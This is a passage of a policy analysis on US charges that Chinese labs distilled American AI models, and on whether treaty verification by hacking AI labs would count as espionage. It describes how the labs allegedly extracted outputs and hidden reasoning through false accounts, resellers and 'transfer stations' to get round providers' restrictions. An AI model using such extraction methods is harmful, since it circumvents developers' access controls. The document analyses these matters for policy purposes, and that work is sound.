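| Moonshot AI | Software engineering and mathematics from the same four families, including data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 | Since at least mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation from Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
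| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini, to improve its M2 model | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Coding and agent skills from Claude and GPT, to improve its Step 4 model | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens of data from GPT-5.5, and data from Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly hid their requests by spreading them across cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained this way.

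Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, yet the agencies list both among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. R1 had come out in January, though the agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released free for anyone to download and build on, so using it wouldn't normally be an offence. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, which the labs' own account records support, but they make the list unreliable on who did what and when.

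The advisory also raises the question of how the agencies knew. An American lab can see which accounts asked which questions, but not which Chinese model was trained on the answers. The agencies may have inferred the link from timing and the Chinese models' behaviour. They may also have had sources inside the Chinese companies. If so, American intelligence had been spying on private AI labs and was publishing some of the results for the benefit of those labs' competitors.

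The agencies' most important claim for the 2015 understanding is that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They repeat it when they assign responsibility, but don't say which officials knew or what those officials did about it. The word "likely" shows that even awareness is a judgment, and the phrase doesn't mean that the government ordered or paid for the campaigns.

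China replied the next day. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, available in translation as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports showed that they had extensively distilled Chinese models. It also described the American labs' geographic restrictions as unfair terms and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

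The ministry also accused Washington of tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security". Beijing was objecting that American security agencies were working for OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Washington had objected in 2014 to Chinese officers working for Chinese steelmakers. The comparison is weak in one respect, because helping a company protect its own product is very different from stealing a competitor's. It is stronger if the advisory is based on intelligence from inside Chinese labs.

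Earlier in the summer, China's Ministry of Commerce answered a similar accusation about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that everyone does it. Both claims could be true, but a government that was sure of its denial would have little need for the second argument.

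### Distillation under the 2015 understanding

The part of China's 2015 promise that is easiest to apply here is the one about giving companies a competitive advantage. The agencies say that distillation shortened the six companies' development times and cut their costs, and all six sell AI products. It is much harder to settle whether distillation is theft, and whether being aware of it amounts to knowingly supporting it, which the promise forbids.

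The argument that it isn't theft begins with the American lab itself sending the answers to the customer. OpenAI's terms even assign ownership of the answers to the user. A customer who then trains a competing model on them has broken a contract, and courts don't usually treat breach of contract as stealing. American trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, so someone who buys a product may take it apart to learn how it works. A company that questions a model to find out what it can do could claim to be doing the same.

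But the same law lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of getting a secret, and opening tens of thousands of false accounts involves misrepresentation. Someone who buys a machine under a false name, after its maker has refused to sell to them, is in a weaker position than an ordinary buyer. The case for theft is strongest where the companies extracted a model's chain of thought, the working it produces before its answer, because labs often hide this from customers to prevent copying. Just Security considers it a novel legal question whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets at all, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better.

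So the answer probably depends on the conduct. Extracting hidden reasoning through fake accounts is reasonably close to theft of confidential business information, but saving the visible answers from a paid subscription is not, even if the terms of use forbid it. The advisory covers both without distinguishing between them.

Critics of the American labs add that the labs trained their own models on text and pictures from other people's websites, often against the sites' terms. Just Security answers that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, while a lab in Beijing is beyond those courts' reach. That is a good reason for a government to step in, but it doesn't make breaking a website's terms theft when a lab in Beijing does it and not when an American lab does.

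On the question of government support, China could argue that knowing about something isn't the same as supporting it. The International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 2007 in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that complicity requires positive action, whereas a state can fail in a duty to prevent by doing nothing. The 2015 promise contains no duty to prevent. Chinese and American experts knew how to write one, because two months earlier they had agreed to a UN list that says states should not "knowingly allow" others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.

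The argument against China is that its government actively supports these companies. Chinese cities subsidise computing power for AI companies, and in 2025 funds belonging to city governments invested in Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. If officials know that a lab depends on distillation and keep paying for the chips it trains on, they are knowingly supporting a company whose main method the US considers theft. China could answer that it supports the company but not the method, just as a government that subsidises a carmaker doesn't thereby support the carmaker's tax evasion. That answer is less convincing the more central distillation is to the business, which may be why the agencies insisted that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement.

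Even if all its allegations are true, the advisory doesn't quite show that China broke its promise. Evidence that an official had given a lab money or access for distillation would bring it much closer.

American officials and writers increasingly base their case on national security instead. Just Security argues that the government should act mainly to keep capabilities extracted from American models out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. But the 2015 understanding allows a state to spy for its army, so the more firmly Washington argues that distillation serves the Chinese military, the less distillation looks like the commercial theft that China promised to stop.

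### American labs and their government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from foreign adversaries, but none of the tasks it gives agencies, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deals specifically with the theft of AI secrets. Most involve defending government networks and protecting infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The order tells prosecutors to prioritise crimes involving identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, but doesn't mention the sections of the Economic Espionage Act under which they had charged Ding.

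The order matters more for the relationship it sets up between the labs and the security agencies. The NSA leads work on a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattacks. Labs whose models pass a certain level may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Formally, a lab remains a private company that may decline to deal with the NSA.

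Three days later Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff and to help the labs secure their data centres, which could include sharing information and giving technical support. The administration's dealings with labs weren't all voluntary. It had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

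The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review process could put sensitive details about models on federal computer systems, which would then attract attackers. Where those details are stored would affect how spying on them is classified. If a Chinese officer read a lab's test results on the NSA's server, almost everyone would call it traditional espionage, even though reading the same results on the lab's own server would be spying on a company.

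The labs are also military suppliers, at least for part of their business. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board in June of that year.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that labs working towards AI with human-level abilities are more like private nuclear facilities than drug companies. He wants the government to go much further than Executive Order 14409 by vetting the labs' staff, auditing their data centres and treating their most dangerous models as state secrets. But if the United States treated labs as strategic assets to the point of classifying a model's weights as a state secret, it could hardly complain that a foreign intelligence service had stolen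 those weights from an ordinary business.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how far a military supplier can remain an ordinary business. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and in early 2026 designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a company's products out of military systems.

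Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

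The dispute supports both the view that a lab is a commercial company and the view that it is a national-security concern. Anthropic set terms for its customers, as a commercial vendor does, and the Pentagon responded by trying to stop buying from it. But a company can be a risk to the military supply chain only if its product matters to the military. The government argued that whoever controls Claude could affect the systems that depend on it, and a foreign intelligence service could give the same reason for wanting to know how Claude works.

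### Chinese labs and their government

Chinese law gives the state broader power to demand help from companies. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. As written, the law would let an officer of the Ministry of State Security ask DeepSeek for its users' conversations or for an engineer's time, and DeepSeek would have to cooperate.

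Chinese officials reply that the law also protects the lawful rights of citizens and organisations and doesn't oblige companies to break foreign laws. The text is vague enough to allow that reading. The United States also compels help, and has used section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. The main difference is that an American company can challenge such an order before a judge, and sometimes does, while no Chinese company is known to have refused a request from the Ministry of State Security and won in court.

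The law sets out what the state may ask of AI labs, but it isn't evidence that any lab has complied. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which found dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These contracts don't prove that DeepSeek was involved, because it publishes its weights, and a contractor can download a model and sell the army a system built on it without the company's knowledge. American officials have also said that DeepSeek willingly helps China's military and intelligence services, but they haven't published the evidence. The United States had already restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation.

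On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology that a company has already made public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

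A government that requires permission to sell a technology abroad has decided that the technology matters for more than the seller's profits. That weakens China's description of distillation as a "normal technical and commercial matter", since a rival could use distillation to acquire some of the abilities of a model that China had refused to export. Export controls don't make a lab part of the state, though, and the United States has used them too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

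The exemption for published technology also affects what spies can target. Anyone can download the weights of many leading Chinese models, so a foreign agency gains little by stealing them. The remaining secrets are unreleased models, training data and methods, and records of which chips a lab has and what it runs on them.

### Strategic assets as targets

The American and Chinese governments both now describe AI as a source of national power, while each insists that the other should leave its companies alone. A state that spies to learn about foreign capabilities can cite these descriptions in its defence. If China's intelligence service broke into an American lab and read the results of the lab's cyberattack tests, it could argue that the NSA thought such results important enough to collect and that the Pentagon had bought the company's models. An American agency that broke into a Chinese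 lab could cite the army contracts and the export controls.

When a government helps its labs, however, its spying looks commercial. Outsiders judge a state's intent partly from what it usually does with its information. The April memorandum promised American labs closer information-sharing with the government. Sharing can be purely defensive, as when the NSA tells Anthropic which accounts belong to a Chinese company. But if the NSA also collected a Chinese lab's training methods to assess a military threat, Beijing would find it hard to believe that the agency shared only the account information with Anthropic. China has the same problem on a larger scale, since its cities own shares in some labs and its law requires all labs to cooperate with its intelligence services.

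Neither effect depends on anyone passing on secrets. No public evidence shows that American agencies have given a Chinese lab's secrets to an American one. But they now have channels for doing so, most of which did not exist in 2015.

A sceptic might object that a defence contract doesn't make a whole company a military target. Ford sells vehicles to armies, but a foreign state that stole its family-car designs would still be doing so to help its own carmakers. Similarly, under the law of war, an attacker may strike only objects that make an effective contribution to military action. Military work also brings in only a small share of the labs' revenue. In mid-2025 OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year, so even if its entire $200 million Pentagon contract had been paid in a single year, it would have made up about 2% of that.

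The objection is right that a contract doesn't justify taking everything. But the law of war is of limited help here, because it governs attacks in armed conflict, not peacetime spying. The competitive-advantage test doesn't depend on contracts, which are only evidence that a state had a security reason to look. Under that test, the NSA's search of Huawei for links to the Chinese army would have been national-security espionage even if the agency had found none.

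Frontier models also differ from Ford's vehicles, which weakens the objection. A lab often sells the army a version of the same model it sells to everyone else, so a spy who learns how the commercial model finds software flaws also learns most of what there is to know about the military one. An aircraft maker, by contrast, designs its military transports and airliners separately, so a spy doesn't need the airliner's plans to learn about the transport.

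The objection still holds for much of the information a lab has. Customers' conversations, prices, salaries and launch dates reveal a good deal about how to compete with the company but little about what a model could do in a war. A Chinese officer would have a plausible national-security reason to copy Anthropic's test results on cyberattacks, but not its price negotiations with an insurance company, regardless of what Anthropic had sold to the Pentagon.

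## Proposals to use intelligence agencies to check AI agreements

The main designs for a verified AI treaty all give intelligence agencies some role in checking compliance, but they differ on whether that role includes hacking. Their safeguards for company secrets mostly apply to inspectors and monitoring equipment, which spies bypass.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten ways of checking an agreement by the access each requires, an approach that later proposals followed. Five are national technical means, which a state can use alone, and three are inspections. The last two need an agreement that covers chip manufacturers, who would build location tracking or automatic reporting into their products.

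The five unilateral methods mainly reveal the location and size of data centres. An analyst can, for instance, roughly estimate how many operations a site's chips perform from its electricity use. Wasil and colleagues concede that these methods are poor at detecting violations in software, such as the use of a banned training algorithm. Hacking the lab's network could reveal such a violation, but it isn't one of the five methods.

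Trade secrets come up in the discussion of inspections. Inspectors might get enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but too little to see what tasks the chips were performing. Satellites need no such limit because they can't photograph source code inside a building. Hacking does need one, which became a problem once later proposals included it.

### Hacking to find hidden chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was one of the first reports to propose using intelligence agencies to check AI agreements. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The report lists "cyber operations" alongside satellites, informants and financial records as ways to find undeclared data centres. It suggests that these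 operations might focus on AI developers, data centres and chip producers, most of which are private companies today.

Other methods can miss a hidden site. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate, so a determined state could power one without the public grid. Even so, Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret sites can be the main safeguard. They would rather track the newest chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make them.

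To check what known chips are doing, Scher and Thiergart rely on methods that need the other side's cooperation. One is to repeat part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, and to report only whether the declaration was true. Another is to slow the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. These methods are designed this way largely to protect secrets. A lab's code reveals how its models work, and Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard it as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A hacker who searched a lab's network for undeclared chips could easily come across the same code, and there would be no trusted data centre to limit what the hacker saw.

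These proposals also assume that governments will by then play a major role in AI development. If so, breaking into a lab would look much more like traditional espionage against a state programme than breaking into Anthropic or DeepSeek does now.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses treaties that rely on tamper-proof devices attached to AI chips, and how a state might evade them. It predicts that intelligence agencies will try to penetrate other countries' intelligence services and militaries to learn of such evasion. "Penetrate" could mean hacking or recruiting an agent. It also predicts that agencies will investigate possible front companies and watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour that might mean they had joined a secret project. An agency doing this would mostly want information about people and places,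 so it would have less reason to copy a company's technology.

### Intelligence as one layer of six

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider role for intelligence agencies. It describes six largely independent layers of checking: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, including human, signals and cyber intelligence. National intelligence would help to find hidden data centres and to check whether a lab had told the truth about its declared ones. The second use covers the intrusion in the opening case.

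Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, which have spent decades building their intelligence services. An international agency with permission to spy would also expose every member to a new risk, whereas national agencies already spy on one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that such tips are irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear facilities.

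Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with strong ones. Chile, for example, might trust the United States to expose Chinese cheating and China to expose American cheating, since each would gain from exposing the other. That seems reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, but it would fail if they agreed to overlook each other's violations.

Intelligence agencies could start checking an AI agreement at short notice because they need no new technology and no cooperation from the other side. Their work is also easier when many people know what a lab is doing. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a state that meant to cheat could use a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about the work.

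Another drawback Baker and colleagues list is that outsiders can't easily check what a spy reports. The nuclear practice partly solves this, because the spy's tip leads to an inspection that produces evidence other governments can see. A log stolen from an AI lab could also prompt an inspection, though the lab might learn from the tip how the spies got in.

Confidentiality is central to their paper. They define it as protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, "especially theft". They would limit staff interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions and have the technical layers analyse data without revealing it. Neither restriction can bind an intruder, who agrees on nothing with the lab beforehand. By their definition, hacking a lab breaches confidentiality even when the purpose is to verify a treaty.

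The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, also published in July 2025, is more sceptical of spying. It groups "intelligence operations" with satellite imagery as techniques that need no cooperation, and says both would probably show in broad terms what another state is doing, such as its investment in chips and power stations. It says unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules about what the chips compute, because states have no reliable knowledge of one another's computing. A single good intrusion could supply a lot of that knowledge, but a government can't count on achieving one, and the logs it finds might be fake.

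They also assume a future treaty may cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies, so any verification method has to be compatible with secrecy. Few governments would accept foreign hacking as a routine way of inspecting their spies' computers.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI later wrote a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and describe its numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

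The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must first report its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit on further training is 10²³ operations.

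These limits are very strict by current standards. The upper one is one-hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the opening case, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The company in that case, running 40,000 chips at 40% of their peak speed, would reach it in about 17 hours.

Scher and colleagues worked out how quickly computing clusters of different sizes could reach each limit, and how useful satellites would be for finding the clusters. They measured size in H100 chips or their equivalent.

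| Chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | High |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Limited |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | None listed |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | None listed |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the upper limit in less than two weeks, and satellites might never see it. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but a photograph won't show whether the chips spent the last three hours training a model or answering customers' queries. To address this, the draft requires all clusters of more than 16 chips to be in declared facilities, with continuous monitoring and, at first, inspectors who have physical access to the chips. A government that distrusted those arrangements would want the site's own records.

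### The ban on research

A limit on compute weakens over time unless research stops too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, few enough to escape monitoring. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

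Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods for training models outside monitored facilities. A technical body set up by the treaty would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

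A verifier of the ban has to look for evidence in code, notes and conversations, because a forbidden experiment may need few chips and leave little trace outside the lab. These are among a lab's most valuable commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues want to find violations with "non-invasive" measures, including interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But the draft also relies on intelligence gathering, and an agency checking whether a researcher had found a better training method would learn most from reading that researcher's files.

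### Article X

Article X of the proposed treaty has the parties monitor one another with their own capabilities, "including intelligence community resources". It doesn't oblige them to spy, because Scher and colleagues think that fear of superintelligence will motivate them enough. The parties can pass what they find to an information division of the treaty's technical body. Precedents cited by Scher and colleagues include North Korea in the 1990s, when intelligence from member states led the IAEA to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium.

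Under the draft, a state that suspects a violation can also request a short-notice inspection. The host country must grant access within 24 hours but doesn't have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own labs. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would have little besides its own intelligence to rely on.

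The draft clearly allows for hacking, since its definition of national technical means includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities as well as satellites and aircraft. It is less clear how much hacking the draft envisions. Its appendix on locating chips covers eleven methods, from satellite imagery to watching the black market, but hacking isn't among them. The appendix also warns that sting operations across borders would raise concerns about sovereignty, which apply at least as well to break-ins.

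The proposed clauses on national technical means follow the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification or deliberately hide things from them. These promises were fairly easy to interpret for satellites. Neither side could blind the other's satellites or build a roof over a missile site to hide it. Applying the same promises to hacking would have very strange results. If an American agency were secretly reading a Beijing lab's logs to check compliance, the lab's engineers might put China in breach by cutting off the agency's access, and encrypting the logs might count as concealment.

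No government would accept that reading. China could argue that the break-in violated its sovereignty and so was not protected, because the draft protects only collection consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". The United States could answer with the view of most of the Tallinn experts, that copying data without causing harm does not violate international law. The clause would leave that dispute unresolved.

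The 1972 treaty also exempted existing construction practices from its ban on concealment. A similar exemption for ordinary computer security would remove much of the difficulty, but the draft has none. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues urge governments to improve the security of AI projects to keep models away from terrorists and rogue states, but a lab can't easily keep those thieves out while leaving a way in for the NSA.

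### Protecting secrets and sharing everything

Two of Article X's instructions are hard to follow together. The information division must take precautions to protect the commercial, industrial and state secrets it receives. But the technical body must give everything it receives or generates to both the United States and China, which each run a separate verification effort built on their existing intelligence agencies, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either.

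Suppose a Chinese lab applies to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations. It has to disclose its code and data, and the officials who review them write a report that describes how the lab selects its training examples. The officials are supposed to protect this information as a trade secret, but they must also send the report to the American government, which has promised its own labs closer information-sharing.

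The two instructions would be consistent if the precautions guarded only against leaks and other countries. A French lab's secrets would then be protected from Germany but go directly to the United States and China, where most of the lab's competitors are. France would not receive American or Chinese secrets in return unless it joined the council or the council chose to share some with it.

Other articles limit the damage by requiring officials who review training data to work under supervision, with logs of what they open and protections against copying, and by barring inspectors from taking away storage devices or data. The technical body can demand copies of a model, but governments can't have models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. Lawyers usually let a specific rule like that prevail over a general one, so model weights would probably stay out of the unfiltered flow of information,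 but no similar rule covers training methods.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left out a filter. They believe that both governments will insist on drawing their own conclusions from their own analysis, and with a filter each would have to trust whoever decided what to remove. That is probably realistic. But it leaves company secrets with the two governments whose companies compete most directly, and the draft has no rule on what their agencies may do with the information afterwards. Its precautions also don't cover anything the agencies collect for themselves, such as what an American officer might learn by hacking a Chinese lab without telling the technical body.

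### Watching rivals without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different use for spies in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that a great power would not let a rival build an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance. It would learn about the project through espionage and then sabotage it, at first covertly, for example by having hackers degrade a training run, and as a last resort by attacking the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build such an AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

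Hacking is essential to this strategy, and no treaty limits what the hackers may take. A state has to know how close its rival is to a dangerous model and where the project is vulnerable, which could mean reading test results, research plans and network diagrams. The strategy also calls on governments to make their own AI industries more competitive, so a state reading a rival lab's research plans would also be trying to help its own companies.

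Critics mainly reply that states can't see enough for the threat to work. The size of a data centre is a poor guide to what the model inside it can do, and an important discovery might exist only in a few people's notes. A government that sees too little will act too late, and one that misreads what it sees may attack a harmless project. More spying would help, but the rival could mistake it for preparation for an attack. The argument is strong, and the draft treaty's estimates of research progress support it, since methods may improve suddenly with little warning.

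The draft treaty also relies on deterrence, so it has some of the same weakness. Article XII allows a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to respond with "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" or with military force, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. Intelligence collected to check compliance could help choose targets. But a government acting under the draft would at least be enforcing a numerical limit that both sides had accepted, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave each government to judge when a rival has become too dangerous.

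### How a treaty changes the stated purpose

A treaty would narrow what a spying state could plausibly claim to be looking for, though it would not settle whether a break-in breached the 2015 understanding. To check a simple compute limit, an agency needs only the four numbers from the opening case. If its officers also copied the training code, outsiders could reasonably ask why. Without a treaty, the agency would say that it wanted to know how capable a rival's models were becoming, and almost everything in a lab is relevant to that, including the code. This is still a national-security purpose, and its breadth makes it easier to claim, but also means that it does little to show that an operation wasn't commercial.

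A treaty that restricts research has much less of this advantage. Under the MIRI draft, an agency caught with a lab's unpublished training methods could say it was checking whether the methods were on the list of permitted techniques.

A treaty also gives the spying state a formal way to raise what it finds. Under the draft, a government that raises a concern must receive an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If an agency found a violation and its government never complained, the claim that the agency had been verifying the treaty would be hard to believe. The lack of a complaint is weaker evidence against that claim if there was no violation to report.

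Parties to the draft treaty would also have agreed to some monitoring in advance, though they could still disagree about whether that included hacking. Countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to any, yet Article X encourages the parties to help one another monitor those countries. A state that broke into a lab in one of them could say it was looking for a danger, but not that it was checking compliance with an agreement. The same is true of any break-in at an American or Chinese lab today, because no treaty of this kind is in force.

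## Whether breaking into a lab to verify a treaty would breach the 2015 commitments

Suppose the United States and China had both joined a treaty that limits training compute, and an American agency secretly entered the network of a private lab in Beijing to check whether the lab was obeying it. To call this a breach of the 2015 understanding, China would have to show that the American government carried out or knowingly supported cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property or confidential business information, and that it meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Of these conditions, only the intent to give a competitive advantage is in serious doubt.

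China repeated its 2015 pledge against commercial espionage to the Trump administration in October 2017. Lawfare argues that the attempt to build a norm against such espionage had already failed by October 2022. It also says that neither China nor the G20 has renewed its 2015 pledge, which isn't quite right about China. Governments still cite the pledge, so it matters what it covers.

### The intrusion and the files

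The agency is part of the American government, and hiring a contractor wouldn't change much, because the understanding also covers theft that a government knowingly supports. An officer who disobeys orders is a harder case. Suppose the agency tells its officers to copy only the chip logs, and one of them also copies the training code and sells it to a company. International lawyers would attribute the whole operation to the United States, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* explains. But that rule doesn't settle whose purpose counts. It should be the purpose behind the agency's orders, since otherwise one corrupt officer could put a government in breach of a promise it was trying to keep. The government would lose that defence if it discovered the sale and let the company keep the code.

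The two presidents plainly meant theft to include copying. An American lawyer might argue that an agency that copies a lab's logs has stolen nothing, because the lab still has them, but the same is true of every trade secret that hackers have copied. Reading the logs on a screen without copying them wouldn't avoid the problem, because an officer who writes down three numbers has obtained everything in the file that was worth keeping secret.

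China wouldn't have to prove that a chip log is a trade secret, because the understanding also protects "other confidential business information". Labs don't usually publish how many chips they run, how hard and on which days, and their competitors would like to know. Under American law, evidence of an offence can still be a trade secret, which weakens the reply the United States could make that evidence of a violation deserves no protection. Since 2016 that law has protected employees who confidentially give officials a trade secret to report a suspected offence, and they would hardly need that protection if evidence of an offence stopped being a secret. The agency also can't know whether there is a violation until it has looked, and if the lab is obeying the treaty, the agency will have taken ordinary business records.

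The lab's private ownership doesn't settle whether a break-in would breach the 2015 commitments. The Strauss Center's *A Conversation on Economic Espionage with Catherine Lotrionte* (2021) summarises a talk in which Lotrionte, a former CIA lawyer, defined economic espionage as a state using its intelligence services to steal from another country's private sector to benefit its own companies. A theft has to meet both parts of that definition. Lotrionte distinguished it from economic intelligence, for example on currencies or trade talks, which American agencies collect to inform policy. An agency checking a treaty takes information from a company, as in economic espionage, but uses it to inform policy, as with economic intelligence.

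China's case would therefore depend on intent, at least under the American wording. An accuser would have a stronger case under the promise that China and Australia exchanged in 2017, because it doesn't specify who must gain the advantage. If an Australian agency broke into a Chinese lab to stop China from pulling ahead in AI, China could say that Australia was seeking an advantage, even if no Australian firm gained anything. Under Xi's spoken version of the American deal, which had no purpose clause, the American agency would be in breach as soon as it copied the logs, but the United States would cite the written version, which has one.

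### How much the agency needs to see

Suppose the Beijing lab ran 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieved 40% of that peak. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is ten times the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At that speed the lab would have passed the limit in under three days.

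The agency needs only rough figures for the number of chips, the running time and the share of peak speed the lab achieved. Even at 20% of peak, the lab would have exceeded the limit fivefold. To stay within it, the lab would have had to run the chips at less than 4% of peak for the whole month.

A competitor would learn little from those numbers. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × parameters (the model's weights) × training tokens. If all 10²⁵ operations went into one training run, parameters times tokens would be about 1.7 × 10²⁴. The competitor couldn't tell from that whether the model had 50 billion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or had 400 billion and was trained on 4 trillion.

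The lab might reply that its chips were answering customers' questions, which the treaty allows. In that case, it kept to the limit only if training used less than about a tenth of the operations. To check, the agency needs workload records showing which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The agency may be able to tell quickly from these records, because a large training run usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging results in step, while a small group of chips can answer a customer alone.

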